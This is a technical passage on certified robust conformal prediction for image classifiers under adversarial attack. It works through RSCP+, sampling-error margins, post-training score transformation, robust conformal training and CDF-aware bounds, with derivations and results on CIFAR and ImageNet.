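RSCP+ treats the estimate ŝ as the score. Calibration then needs no correction, because the rank argument applies to estimates directly. The attack still has to be accounted for, and Yan and colleagues use the exact averages to bound how far an attacker can raise the true label's estimated score. Let X be the clean test image, Y its true label and x̃ the perturbed input.

1. From the clean estimate to the clean average. By Hoeffding's inequality, s(X, Y) ≤ ŝ(X, Y) + b, except with probability β.
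2. From the clean average to the perturbed average. The smoothing bound gives s(x̃, Y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(s(X, Y)) + r/σ ), without exception.
3. From the perturbed average to the perturbed estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality again, ŝ(x̃, Y) ≤ s(x̃, Y) + b, except with probability β.

Since Φ and Φ⁻¹ are increasing functions, the three combine into

ŝ(x̃, Y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( ŝ(X, Y) + b ) + r/σ ) + b.

The chance that step 1 or step 3 fails is at most the sum of the two separate chances, 2β. This sum is the failure budget η, so β = η/2.

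Calibration has to pay for the budget. Instead of the 1 − α quantile of the calibration estimates, RSCP+ takes the quantile at level 1 − α + η as its threshold q̂. The clean estimate ŝ(X, Y) then exceeds q̂ with probability at most α − η. If it doesn't, and the two Hoeffding bounds hold, the last inequality is still true with q̂ in place of ŝ(X, Y). RSCP+ therefore keeps each label y for which

ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( q̂ + b ) + r/σ ) + b.

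The true label can be left out of the prediction set only if the conformal step misses it or a sampling bound fails, and the total probability of these failures is at most (α − η) + η = α. So robust coverage is at least 1 − α for any N. If q̂ + b reaches 1, Φ⁻¹ is infinite and the prediction set includes every label.

The budget itself changes the threshold very little. Yan and colleagues set β = 0.001, so η = 0.002 and they calibrate at 90.2% instead of 90%. With 5,000 calibration points, that moves the threshold from the 4,501st score to the 4,511th.

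The project page of Yan and colleagues gives the calibration level with the wrong sign, as 1 − α − 2β. The paper has 1 − α + 2β, as does the summary by Jeary and colleagues, and the proof requires the plus sign. For an implementation that used the minus sign, the same argument would guarantee coverage of only 1 − α − 4β, or 89.6% at these settings.

The defender cannot compute the clean estimate ŝ(X, Y) for the test image, because they see only x̃ and have no clean image to add noise to. The clean estimate is used only in the proof. If the clean image had gone through the same procedure as the calibration images, its score would have been exchangeable with the calibration scores, which is all the rank argument requires.

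The margin is no larger for ImageNet's thousand labels than for CIFAR10's ten, because coverage concerns only the true label. If the Hoeffding bound fails for a wrong label, the prediction set may gain or lose that label, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

Unlike the exact score, RSCP+ does not guarantee coverage over the whole ball at once. Step 3 can fail separately at each perturbed input, so the guarantee holds only for a perturbation that the attacker fixes before the defender draws the noise.

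In the two-label example, q̂ is 0 and b is 0.116, so the corrected threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.116) + 0.5) + 0.116, or about 0.36. Under attack, the true label's estimated score stays far below this threshold, while the wrong label's is close to 1. RSCP+ therefore returns only the true label practically every time, whereas the uncorrected method left it out in 40% of cases.

### A tighter bound, but only for the input that arrives

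Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the score, so its margin must be wide enough for the most variable score possible, which is 0 on half the noisy copies and 1 on the other half. Many scores vary much less. If the classifier gives "horse" a probability between 0.02 and 0.10 on every noisy copy of an image, 256 copies give a far more precise estimate of the average than the margin of 0.116 indicates.

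The empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of this. It measures the sample variance V of the N scores and uses it in the margin:

b_Bern = √( 2V · ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 · ln(2/β) / ( 3(N − 1) ).

The first term is small when V is small. The second term accounts for estimating the variance from the same samples. It shrinks like 1/N, faster than Hoeffding's margin, which shrinks like 1/√N.

At N = 256 and β = 0.001, the second term of the Bernstein margin is 0.070, so the margin is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.116 only for scores with a standard deviation below about 0.19. At N = 4,096, the second term is 0.004, and a score with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a Bernstein margin of 0.010, compared with 0.029 from Hoeffding's inequality.

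Yan and colleagues can use this bound in step 3, because the defender has the perturbed input and can measure the variance of its noisy scores. They can't use it in step 1. That step concerns the clean image, which the defender never sees, and the variance at x̃ is no substitute because the attacker chose x̃. Step 1 needs a margin that holds whatever the variance is, and Hoeffding's inequality provides one. The improved rule keeps a label y when

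ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( q̂ + b ) + r/σ ) + b_Bern,

where b_Bern now differs from label to label and from image to image. The proof is otherwise the same. Yan and colleagues found that the improvement was slight on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 but could be large on ImageNet, once they had also changed the score.

### Why the sets contain every label

In the running example, r/σ is 0.5 and RSCP raises a calibrated threshold of 0.80 to 0.91. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, RSCP+ first adds the margin of 0.116 to get 0.916. The smoothing bound raises this to Φ(1.380 + 0.5), or 0.970, and adding the second margin gives about 1.09. No HPS or APS score can exceed 1, so every prediction set includes every label.

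The next table repeats the calculation for other values of N, using Hoeffding's margin in both places and keeping the calibrated threshold at 0.80. The last column is for the earlier picture, assuming its estimates equal its average probabilities of 0.58 for cat, 0.24 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.06 for horse.

| Noisy copies, N | Margin b | Corrected threshold | Probability a label needs | Prediction set |
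|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 1.09 | none | every label |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 1.00 | none | every label |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 4.4% | cat, dog, fox, horse |
| 16,384 | 0.015 | 0.93 | 6.7% | cat, dog, fox |
| no limit (exact average) | 0 | 0.91 | 9.0% | cat, dog, fox |

It takes a little over 1,000 copies for the threshold to drop below 1, and nearly 10,000 to exclude horse from the prediction set. With the Bernstein margin, 4,096 copies would be enough to exclude horse if the standard deviation of its score were below about 0.15.

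With 256 copies, the Bernstein bound can't help, because its margin is 0.070 even for a score that never varies, and 0.970 + 0.070 is still above 1. Choosing another β doesn't help either. With a 90% target, β has to stay below 0.05, since otherwise the budget would use up all of α. Even at that limit, Hoeffding's margin is 0.076, which gives a threshold of 1.03, and the higher quantile that such a large budget requires would raise it further.

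The same arithmetic explains what Yan and colleagues measured. They used σ = 2r and N = 256 on all three data sets, so r/σ was 0.5. At these settings, RSCP+ with Hoeffding margins returns every label whenever the calibrated threshold is above about 0.64. For HPS, this happens when more than about a tenth of the images have a true label with an average probability below 0.36. That condition is easily met by a noise-trained CIFAR10 classifier that is wrong on a quarter of clean images, and CIFAR100 and ImageNet are harder. The coverage and the uncorrected set sizes in the table below were measured on images under attack.

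| Data set and score | RSCP coverage, no correction | RSCP average set size, no correction | RSCP+ average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, HPS | 93.54% | 2.108 | 10 |
| CIFAR10, APS | 95.68% | 2.751 | 10 |
| CIFAR100, HPS | 93.43% | 14.30 | 100 |
| CIFAR100, APS | 93.53% | 16.19 | 100 |
| ImageNet, HPS | 94.12% | 16.64 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, APS | 95.36% | 51.72 | 1,000 |

An average set size of exactly 10 out of 10 means that every image in all 50 random splits got the full set of labels, as expected from a threshold above 1, which includes every label however clear the image is.

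On CIFAR10, RSCP+ returned all ten labels at every radius and noise level that Yan and colleagues tried with HPS and the Bernstein margin, while the uncorrected sets averaged between 2.0 and 5.8 labels. They tested radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 with the noise level σ at twice the radius, and then σ from 0.125 to 1 at the smallest radius. Adding 500 more calibration images didn't help either, because the margin depends on the number of noisy copies per image, not the number of images.

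Yan and colleagues attribute the trivial sets mainly to the conservativeness of RSCP, by which they mean that the sets grow when the threshold is raised to allow for an attack. They add that requiring a proven guarantee makes this worse. In the running example, however, the sampling margins matter more. Even with no attack (r = 0), the two margins alone would raise the threshold from 0.80 to 1.03 and make the set trivial. The uncorrected results also suggest that the margins matter more, because those sets include the full increase for the attack and still average only about two labels on CIFAR10.

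A margin of 0.116 enlarges the prediction sets so much because most HPS scores are close to 1. At most ten labels can have a probability of 0.1 or more, so on ImageNet at least 990 of the 1,000 labels must score above 0.9. In that range, a plausible label and an absurd one often differ by a few hundredths, and raising a threshold by 0.1 admits every label.

Jeary and colleagues also blame the trivial sets that RSCP+ often produces on the double correction, which raises the threshold and lowers the test scores. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski say the same of corrected RSCP. But bounding every calibration score instead would not have solved the problem in the example with 256 copies, at least with Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding margin of 0.164 raises the threshold to 0.964, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.989, and the test score still needs its own margin.

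Hoeffding's margin shrinks as the number of copies N grows, but it halves only when N quadruples. Going from 256 copies to 10,000 divides the margin by about six and multiplies the passes through the network by about 40. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 copies per input on CIFAR10. Even with that many, the RSCP sets corrected for sampling error grew quickly with the radius and contained nearly all ten labels at the larger radii.

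## Reshaping the score after training, and training for smaller robust sets

In the same 2024 paper, Yan and colleagues propose two remedies for the trivial sets of RSCP+. Both change the score but keep the RSCP+ proof. Post-training transformation (PTT) applies a fixed function to the scores of an existing classifier. Robust conformal training (RCT) retrains part of the classifier to make its robust sets smaller.

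### Excess coverage

Leave sampling error aside for now and let F be the cumulative distribution function of S̃(X, Y), the smoothed score of the true label on clean images. Ordinary calibration chooses the threshold q̃ so that F(q̃) = 1 − α. RSCP raises it to q̃ + r/σ, and on clean images the true label then passes more often than it needs to. The excess coverage is

F(q̃ + r/σ) − F(q̃) ≈ f(q̃) · r/σ,

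where f is the slope of F, or in other words the density of scores at the threshold. If 1% of images have a true-label score within 0.1 above the threshold, the density there is 0.1. With r/σ = 0.5, coverage then goes from 90% to about 95%. The approximation treats the density as constant between the two thresholds, so it can be well off when r/σ is large, and the true excess can never be more than α.

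Excess coverage is a reasonable proxy for set size because a higher threshold admits more true and wrong labels, although excess coverage counts only the true ones and set size depends mostly on the wrong ones. The formula implies that excess coverage can be reduced in two ways. Adding noise lowers r/σ but makes the classifier less accurate. PTT instead reduces the number of scores near the threshold.

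### Changing the score before the averaging

Applying any increasing function, such as Φ⁻¹, to every score leaves ordinary prediction sets unchanged. The cat-and-dog image, for example, has scores of 0.44, 0.57 and 0.99 and a threshold of 0.58. Squaring them all gives scores of 0.19, 0.32 and 0.98 and a threshold of 0.34, so the set is still {cat, dog}.

Yan and colleagues state this for every non-decreasing function, but that is slightly too broad. A constant function is non-decreasing, yet it gives every label the same score, so the prediction set includes them all. Flat stretches in a function can therefore add labels to a set, although they can't reduce coverage.

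Reshaping the base score before smoothing changes robust sets, because their threshold rises by a fixed amount, r/σ, however widely the scores are spread. The smoothing bound holds for any base score between 0 and 1, so the limit on the attacker's effect stays at r/σ. Stretching the smoothed scores would gain nothing, because doubling S̃ would double both the distances between scores and the amount by which an attacker could raise them.

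Transforming the scores before averaging them can change the order of the smoothed scores, because the new average doesn't depend only on the old one. For example, a label that scores 0.5 on every noisy copy has the same average as one that scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. After squaring, the averages are 0.25 and 0.5. The effect on ordinary sets, before the threshold was raised, was small. On CIFAR10 with HPS, these sets had an average of 1.482 labels with the original score and 1.468 with PTT.

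### Ranking, then a sigmoid

PTT has two steps. It first compares a base score s with the true-label scores of 500 labelled images, the holdout set, which the developer uses for nothing else:

u = (number of holdout scores that s exceeds) / 500.

This transformation puts any score on a known scale. Whatever the score's original distribution, u for the true label of a new image is close to uniform between 0 and 1, so about 90% of true labels have a u below 0.9.

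The second step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

S_PTT = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(u − c)/T ) ).

The centre c is set to 1 − α, which is 0.9 here, and the temperature T controls how steeply the function rises. With T = 1/400, the value used in the experiments, a rank of 0.89 becomes 0.018, a rank of 0.90 becomes 0.5 and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.982.

To find the density at the threshold, start with the uniform rank u. The transformed score is at most v exactly when u ≤ c + T · ln( v/(1 − v) ). Since u is uniform, the right-hand side is also the probability of this event, and its slope in v is

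T / ( v(1 − v) ).

Before smoothing, the threshold is the transformed value of the rank 1 − α. With c = 1 − α this is v = 0.5, where the slope is 4T, or 0.01 for T = 1/400. The uniform rank had a slope of 1, so the sigmoid reduces the density of scores at the threshold by a factor of 100. A small T therefore helps. The paper's appendix gives the slope as the inverse, 1/(4T), and recommends a large T, but its main text recommends a small one, which agrees with the derivation.

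The factor of 100 applies to the base score, but averaging over noise fills the gap again because many images have noisy copies on both sides of the jump. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the slope of the base score as an approximation and check on CIFAR10 that the density of the smoothed scores at the threshold also falls.

PTT also accommodates the sampling margins, which the density argument omits. Suppose 450 of the 500 holdout scores are below 0.80. With HPS, the transformed score is then close to 0 when a label's probability is above 0.20 and close to 1 when it is below. Its average over noisy copies is roughly the share of copies on which the label's probability is below 0.20. PTT is therefore similar to the later method BinCP, which uses an exact yes-or-no test.

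If calibration puts the threshold at 0.50, the RSCP+ correction with 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5 raises it to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.50 + 0.116) + 0.5 ) + 0.116 ≈ 0.90.

A label then stays in the set if its probability reaches 0.20 on at least about a tenth of the copies. If the probability of "horse" never goes above 0.10, its score is almost exactly 1 and the label is excluded. With plain HPS, it was included because the corrected threshold was 1.09.

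The margins haven't become any smaller, and the sets are still trivial whenever the calibrated threshold is above about 0.64.

### Why the guarantee survives

The calibration and test scores now all depend on the holdout set, so they are no longer independent of each other, but they are still exchangeable. Once the holdout images are fixed, PTT is a fixed function, like the classifier after training, so the rank argument applies. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every possible holdout set, and so also on average over them.

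The holdout set has to be separate from the calibration set. Otherwise each calibration score, unlike the test score, would be ranked in a list that contains it, which would break the symmetry between calibration and test scores.

The sigmoid keeps the transformed score between 0 and 1, as the smoothing bound and Hoeffding's inequality require. Nothing else in the RSCP+ proof depends on the choice of score. Applying PTT adds about 10% to the time needed to compute the scores. The extra work is a search through 500 sorted numbers for each label and noisy copy, so a larger network doesn't slow the search.

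### A one-dimensional example, and a case where PTT fails

Yan and colleagues work out one case exactly. Each input is a single number x, and the two labels are equally common. Inputs labeled −1 are uniform between −0.5 and 0, and those labeled +1 are uniform between 0 and 0.5. The classifier's probability for +1 rises linearly from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5. The target coverage is 90%, the radius is 0.01, and the averages are exact. The scores are already uniform, so the ranking step is unnecessary, and a jump from 0 to 1 replaces the sigmoid, as its limit when T goes to 0.

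| Smoothing level σ | Excess coverage, HPS | Average set size, HPS | Excess coverage, PTT | Average set size, PTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 points | 0.98 | 2 points | 0.92 |
| 0.032 | 10 points | 1.15 | 2 points | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 1.62 | 2 points | 0.92 |

By symmetry, we need only consider label −1. Ordinary calibration accepts this label up to x = −0.05, which covers 90% of its inputs. At σ = 0.1, RSCP raises the threshold by r/σ = 0.1 to allow for an attack of size r = 0.01. But near x = −0.05 the smoothed HPS score rises by only about 2.5 per unit of x, so the attack can raise the score by at most about 0.025, a quarter of the increase in the threshold. As a result, RSCP accepts label −1 about 0.04 further along x than ordinary calibration does, when 0.01 further would have been enough.

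With PTT, the base score for label −1 is 0 to the left of −0.05 and 1 to the right. Its smoothed score is the straight line (x + 0.05)/σ, which has the steepest slope the smoothing bound allows. The attack can raise the score by exactly 0.1, and the new threshold accepts the label 0.01 further along. This adds 2 points of coverage at any σ. With HPS, reducing the noise makes the result worse, because r/σ grows while the score barely gets steeper.

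The jump is the one-dimensional version of the half-space that makes the smoothing bound exact. Yan and colleagues also prove that, in this example, no other increasing score with the same threshold has a lower density there. An image classifier doesn't have this simple geometry, so the improvement on images has to be measured.

They also constructed a case in which PTT makes the sets larger. The data are the same, but the target is 50%, and outside the range of the data the classifier is almost undecided, with a slight preference for the wrong label. Heavy noise carries many copies into that region. The original score is close to 0.5 there and does little harm, but the jump turns the slight preference into a score of 0 or 1. With r/σ = 0.01, PTT shrank the average set from 0.512 labels to 0.504 at σ = 0.1 and from 0.529 to 0.511 at σ = 0.2, but enlarged it from 0.525 to 0.529 at σ = 0.3.

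The harm is tiny, and the example differs slightly from PTT as used in practice because it skips the ranking step and puts the jump at a score of 0.5, rather than at the median true-label score of 0.25. Yan and colleagues consider such a failure unlikely with real data and saw none in their experiments. Still, the example shows that PTT isn't guaranteed to produce smaller sets.

### Training for small robust sets

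RCT builds on conformal training, a method from Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. Normally a developer trains a classifier for accuracy and adds the prediction sets afterwards, so training takes no account of how large they will be. Conformal training simulates calibration and prediction on every batch of training images and penalises large sets. RCT adds the noise and the higher threshold of RSCP to the simulation:

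1. Split the batch into a calibration part and a prediction part.
2. For each image, average the HPS score over eight noisy copies and apply Φ⁻¹.
3. Compute a soft threshold from the calibration part, using a smooth approximation to sorting, and add r/σ.
4. For every label y of every image in the prediction part, compute a soft membership m(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(threshold − score)/T_train)). It is close to 1 for labels well inside the set and close to 0 for labels well outside.
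5. Adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the loss

[ 1 − m(true label) ] + λ · max( 0, [sum of m(y) over all labels] − 1 ).

The soft versions are necessary because training uses gradients. An ordinary prediction set either includes a label or excludes it, and a tiny change in the model's weights usually doesn't change which, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The first term of the loss rewards sets that contain the true label. The second penalises size beyond a single label, with a weight λ of 1 on CIFAR10 and 0.01 on CIFAR100.

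Stutz and colleagues found that plain probabilities gave gradients too small to learn from, so they used log-probabilities instead. RSCP can't use logarithms because its base score has to stay between 0 and 1. According to Yan and colleagues, Φ⁻¹ solves the problem in much the same way, since it also stretches the scale near the ends.

The guarantee does not depend on the soft threshold, because the developer discards it after training and calibrates as usual on fresh data. A poor approximation can only make the sets larger. To save time, Yan and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, starting from random weights. This took about 95 minutes for CIFAR10 on two graphics cards, compared with 50 minutes for conformal training without noise. They did not try RCT on ImageNet.

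On CIFAR10 with HPS and the uncorrected RSCP procedure, conformal training reduced the average set size only when it simulated the noise. The original classifier gave sets of 2.108 labels on average. Ordinary conformal training increased this to 3.501, while RCT, which simulates the noise, reduced it to 1.929. PTT alone reduced it to 1.779 without any training, slightly better than the 1.864 from combining PTT with RCT. With APS, the combination was better, averaging 1.895 labels compared with 2.202 for PTT alone.

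### Set sizes in 2024

The next table gives average set sizes for RSCP+ at the same settings as before, with 256 noisy copies and a radius of 0.125 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. A dash means there is no reported result.

| Data set and score | Original score | PTT | PTT, Bernstein margin | PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, HPS | 10 | 2.294 | 2.152 | 2.294 |
| CIFAR10, APS | 10 | 2.685 | – | 2.824 |
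| CIFAR100, HPS | 100 | 26.06 | – | 18.30 |
| CIFAR100, APS | 100 | 21.96 | – | 20.01 |
| ImageNet, HPS | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.12 | – |
| ImageNet, APS | 1,000 | 94.66 | 70.87 | – |

These were the first informative sets whose guarantee holds for a finite number of noisy copies. Later methods improved on them, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP outperforms RSCP+.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from PTT. RCT made a clear difference only on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10 it changed nothing with HPS and made the sets larger with APS. Results were similar for HPS on CIFAR10 at other settings. Adding RCT to PTT increased the average set size from 3.269 to 3.413 at a radius of 0.25 and from 5.559 to 5.603 at a radius of 0.5. At the smallest radius, it reduced the average slightly with σ = 0.125 (from 3.341 to 3.282) but increased it with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

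One possible reason is that the simulation in training includes neither PTT nor the sampling margins, so RCT optimizes different sets from the ones the developer finally uses. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) argues more generally that the soft set size used in conformal training has no guaranteed relation to the actual set size, so the gradients may point the wrong way.

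A few trivial splits raise some of the averages. The ImageNet figure of 59.12 has a standard deviation of 135.87 over the 50 random splits. One split whose prediction sets contain all 1,000 labels and 49 splits averaging about 40 would produce both numbers. The CIFAR100 figure of 26.06 is consistent with two trivial splits and an average of about 23 for the rest. RCT's 18.30 has a standard deviation of only 1.08, so part of its advantage on CIFAR100 comes from avoiding the trivial splits.

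The Bernstein margin matters so much on ImageNet because it raises the limit on the calibrated threshold. For a label that scores almost 1 on every noisy copy, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.116, so the limit rises from about 0.64 to about 0.72. With HPS, the threshold apparently fell between these two limits on most ImageNet splits.

More noisy copies reduce both the margins and the risk of a trivial split. The table shows average set sizes for PTT with HPS.

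| Noisy copies, N | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | – | 39.95 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 2.294 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.094 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.954 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| 2,048 | 1.867 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 1.816 | – | – |

On attacked images, with 256 copies and no correction, PTT's prediction sets averaged 1.779 labels on CIFAR10, 10.78 on CIFAR100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. With enough copies, the correction enlarges the sets only slightly, but on CIFAR10 that takes 16 times as many passes through the network.

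Jeary and colleagues tested PTT independently and had much less success. They kept the 500 holdout images, the centre and the temperature, and used 1,024 noisy copies. Their radii were far smaller, at 0.03 for CIFAR10 and 0.02 for the other data sets, which should have made the task easier. Yet the average set had 8.357 of the 10 labels on CIFAR10, 26.4 of 100 on CIFAR100 and 90.6 of 200 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Many splits gave trivial sets and others gave quite reasonable ones, depending on which images were held out. The CIFAR10 average and its spread would be consistent with sets of three or four labels in about a quarter of the splits and all ten labels in the rest.

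Their networks had not been trained on noisy images, which probably explains part of the difference. The steepness of the sigmoid may explain more. With 500 holdout images, sampling error typically shifts the estimated 90% point by 1.3 percentage points, while the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98 within one percentage point of rank. If the jump lands at the true 88.7% point, 11.3% of true labels score close to 1 before smoothing. Calibration can leave out only 10%, so unless the noise spreads the scores out enough, the threshold also ends up close to 1 and the set is trivial. Using a larger holdout set, or centring the sigmoid slightly above 1 − α, should make this rarer.

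Yan and colleagues used the same 500 holdout images in all 50 splits, so their standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of holdout set. Jeary and colleagues drew a new holdout set for each split, which better reflects the risk a developer takes when setting up PTT for the first time.

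## Bounding the score from its whole distribution

RSCP allows for the largest change that any score with the same average could undergo. CDF-aware sets (CAS), the 2024 method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, also take into account how a label's score varies across the noisy copies, as described by its cumulative distribution function (CDF). This rules out many of the worst cases that RSCP must allow for, so the allowance for an attack can be smaller.

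From here on, all scores are conformity scores, so larger values mean a better fit and the prediction set includes every label with a score of at least q. The running example's HPS threshold of 0.80 becomes a TPS threshold of 0.20.

### What the average leaves out

The defender sees only the perturbed input x̃ and has to ask how high a label's score might have been at the clean input. If the score averages p over noisy copies of x̃, RSCP's bound says that the clean average was at most

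Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ).

RSCP lowers the threshold by r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale instead of changing the test scores, but the resulting sets match those from raising every test score to this bound.

Suppose r/σ = 0.5 and a label's score is uniformly distributed between 0.6 and 0.8 over the noisy copies. The average is 0.7, and the bound is Φ(0.524 + 0.5), or about 0.847, which is higher than the score on any copy. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so if the score has zero probability of exceeding 0.8 around x̃, the same is true around the clean input, and the clean average cannot be above 0.8.

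The bound is too high because it must also hold for a half-space score that is 1 on 70% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. This score has the same average, 0.7, and that average can rise to 0.847. The actual score's values on the noisy copies are distributed very differently, but RSCP uses only their average.

### From cumulative probabilities to a bound

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) had already found a bound that uses the whole distribution. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, they applied it to the confidence of a smoothed classifier, and CAS applies it to conformity scores. It takes four steps:

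1. Choose cut points 0 = b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m = 1, which divide the range of scores into bins.
2. For each cut point, find F_j, the probability that a noisy copy of the observed input scores at most b_j.
3. Lower each of these probabilities as far as an attack could account for: G_j = Φ( Φ⁻¹(F_j) − r/σ ).
4. Treat the G_j as a new cumulative distribution, count every score in a bin as the bin's upper end, and take the average:

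upper bound = b₂ · G₂ + b₃ · (G₃ − G₂) + … + b_m · (G_m − G_{m−1}).

Step 3 applies the half-space argument again, this time to the function that equals 1 when the score is at most b_j and 0 otherwise. Its values lie between 0 and 1 and its average at the observed input is F_j, so its average at any input within r is at least G_j. A lower cumulative probability leaves more weight on high scores, so steps 3 and 4 both err on the high side.

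The table shows the calculation for the evenly spread score, with cut points at 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.

| Bin | Share of copies, observed input | Share after the shift | Score counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50% | 30.9% | 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50% | 69.1% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The upper bound is 0.309 × 0.7 + 0.691 × 0.8, or about 0.769, compared with 0.847 from the average alone.

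Much of the remaining increase comes from rounding up. Even with no attack, these cut points would give 0.75 for a score that averages 0.70. Cut points at every hundredth lower the bound to about 0.73, close to the limit of 0.728 with infinitely many cut points. Extra cut points add little computing time.

With enough cut points, the CDF bound is never worse than the bound from the average. The average score equals the probability of scoring above t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. The CDF bound applies the function g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) to each probability and then averages, whereas RSCP averages first and then applies g. Since g is concave, averaging last gives the smaller bound, by Jensen's inequality. The two bounds are equal only if the probability of scoring above t is the same for every t, which means the score is always 0 or 1.

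With coarse cut points, rounding can cancel this advantage. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that combining both kinds of information would give a bound provably at least as tight as either alone, but they use only the CDF, which gave tighter bounds in practice. Massena and colleagues also describe the CAS bound as generally tighter than RSCP's.

The CDF bound cannot be improved without more information, because some score reaches it exactly. That score increases in steps in the direction of the perturbation, so the points scoring above each cut point form a half-space.

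In the running example, RSCP kept fox, whose average probability is 0.12, because its upper bound of 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.20. If fox's probability is spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.20 over the noisy copies, the CDF bound with fine cut points is only 0.14. CAS then leaves fox out and returns {cat, dog}, the same set as ordinary conformal prediction on the smoothed scores. If fox had a probability near 1 on 12% of the copies and near 0 on the others, CAS would keep it, as RSCP does.

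### Raise the test scores or lower the calibration scores

CAS can apply its bound in two places. The test-time variant calibrates as usual and keeps each label whose upper bound at x̃ is at least q. The clean input lies within r of x̃, so the upper bound at x̃ is at least the clean score. The robust set for x̃ therefore contains every label in the ordinary set for the clean input, so its coverage is at least 1 − α.

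The calibration-time variant computes a lower bound s↓ on the true label's smoothed score over the whole ball of radius r for each calibration point. The steps are the same as for the upper bound, except that step 3 adds r/σ and every score counts as its bin's lower end. The threshold q↓ is the ⌊(n + 1)α⌋-th smallest of these lower bounds. At test time, the method keeps each label whose plain smoothed score at x̃ is at least q↓.

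The proof considers a number that nobody can compute, the lower bound s↓(X, Y) for the clean test image X and its true label Y. It depends on (X, Y) in exactly the way that the calibration bounds depend on their own images and labels, so all n + 1 lower bounds are exchangeable. By the rank argument, s↓(X, Y) ≥ q↓ with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, every x̃ within r of X satisfies

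s(x̃, Y) ≥ s↓(X, Y) ≥ q↓,

and the prediction set at x̃ contains the true label.

With RSCP's bound and exact averages, both variants return the same sets. That bound is a single increasing function of the average, so it preserves the order of the scores, and lowering the calibration scores has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The CDF bound can change the order because two labels with the same average can have different bounds. On CIFAR10, CAS gave smaller sets when it applied the bound at calibration time, while RSCP's results were about the same either way.

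Computing the bounds at calibration time also takes less computation, because it requires one bound per calibration point and none afterwards. The test-time variant needs a bound for every label of every new input. With 1,000 calibration images and 10,000 ImageNet queries, each with 1,000 possible labels, the test-time variant needs 10 million bounds instead of 1,000.

Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both variants on CIFAR10 with 204 calibration images and 100 test images. The calibration-time variant took 0.94 seconds and the test-time variant took 3.08 seconds. These times evidently exclude running the network, since 10,000 noisy copies of each calibration image require about two million passes. The calibration-time variant therefore saves time only on the smaller part of the computation.

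The lower bounds also estimate the coverage that remains under attack with the ordinary threshold. This estimate is higher with CAS than with RSCP, but like RSCP's τ, it needs the correction by Massena and colleagues to be a valid certificate.

### Correcting for a finite number of noisy copies

A program has to estimate the cumulative probabilities from N noisy copies, just as it has to estimate the average. CAS corrects for this estimation error at calibration time by bounding the error of every calibration score, an approach Yan and colleagues had rejected when they designed RSCP+.

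For the calibration points, the correction relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For N independent draws, the observed cumulative distribution differs from the true one by at most

√( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

at every value simultaneously, except with probability β. This margin is about as wide as Hoeffding's for a single average, although it covers every cut point, so finer bins don't use up any of the failure budget. To be safe, CAS adds the margin to each observed cumulative probability before the shift by r/σ. This moves weight towards low scores and makes the lower bound lower.

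At test time, the program needs only the average score at x̃, so CAS adds the empirical Bernstein margin to each label's estimated average.

CAS splits the failure budget η equally between the n calibration points and the test input's K labels, giving η/(2n) to each point and η/(2K) to each label. To account for this budget, it sets its threshold at level α − η instead of α.

Write q↓ for the threshold at this level from exact lower bounds, q₊ for its corrected estimate, and s₊ for the estimated test score plus its Bernstein margin. The proof is then a chain of four inequalities:

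q₊ ≤ q↓ ≤ s↓(X, Y) ≤ s(x̃, Y) ≤ s₊(x̃, Y).

The first can fail only if some calibration bound is wrong, which has probability at most η/2. The second is the rank argument and fails with probability at most α − η. The third always holds, and the fourth fails with probability at most η/2. The probability that any of them fails is therefore at most α. As with RSCP+, the attacker has to fix the perturbation before the defender draws the test noise.

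With 150 calibration points, N = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the DKW margin is 0.023. For the score that ranges evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, this margin reduces the lower bound with fine cut points from 0.67 to 0.63, a drop of about twice the margin. The drop is larger than the margin because the shift by r/σ raises the chance of a score near zero from 2.3% to almost 7%. With 2,000 copies instead of 10,000, the lower bound falls to 0.58, which is still better than the 0.51 that the average alone would give without sampling error.

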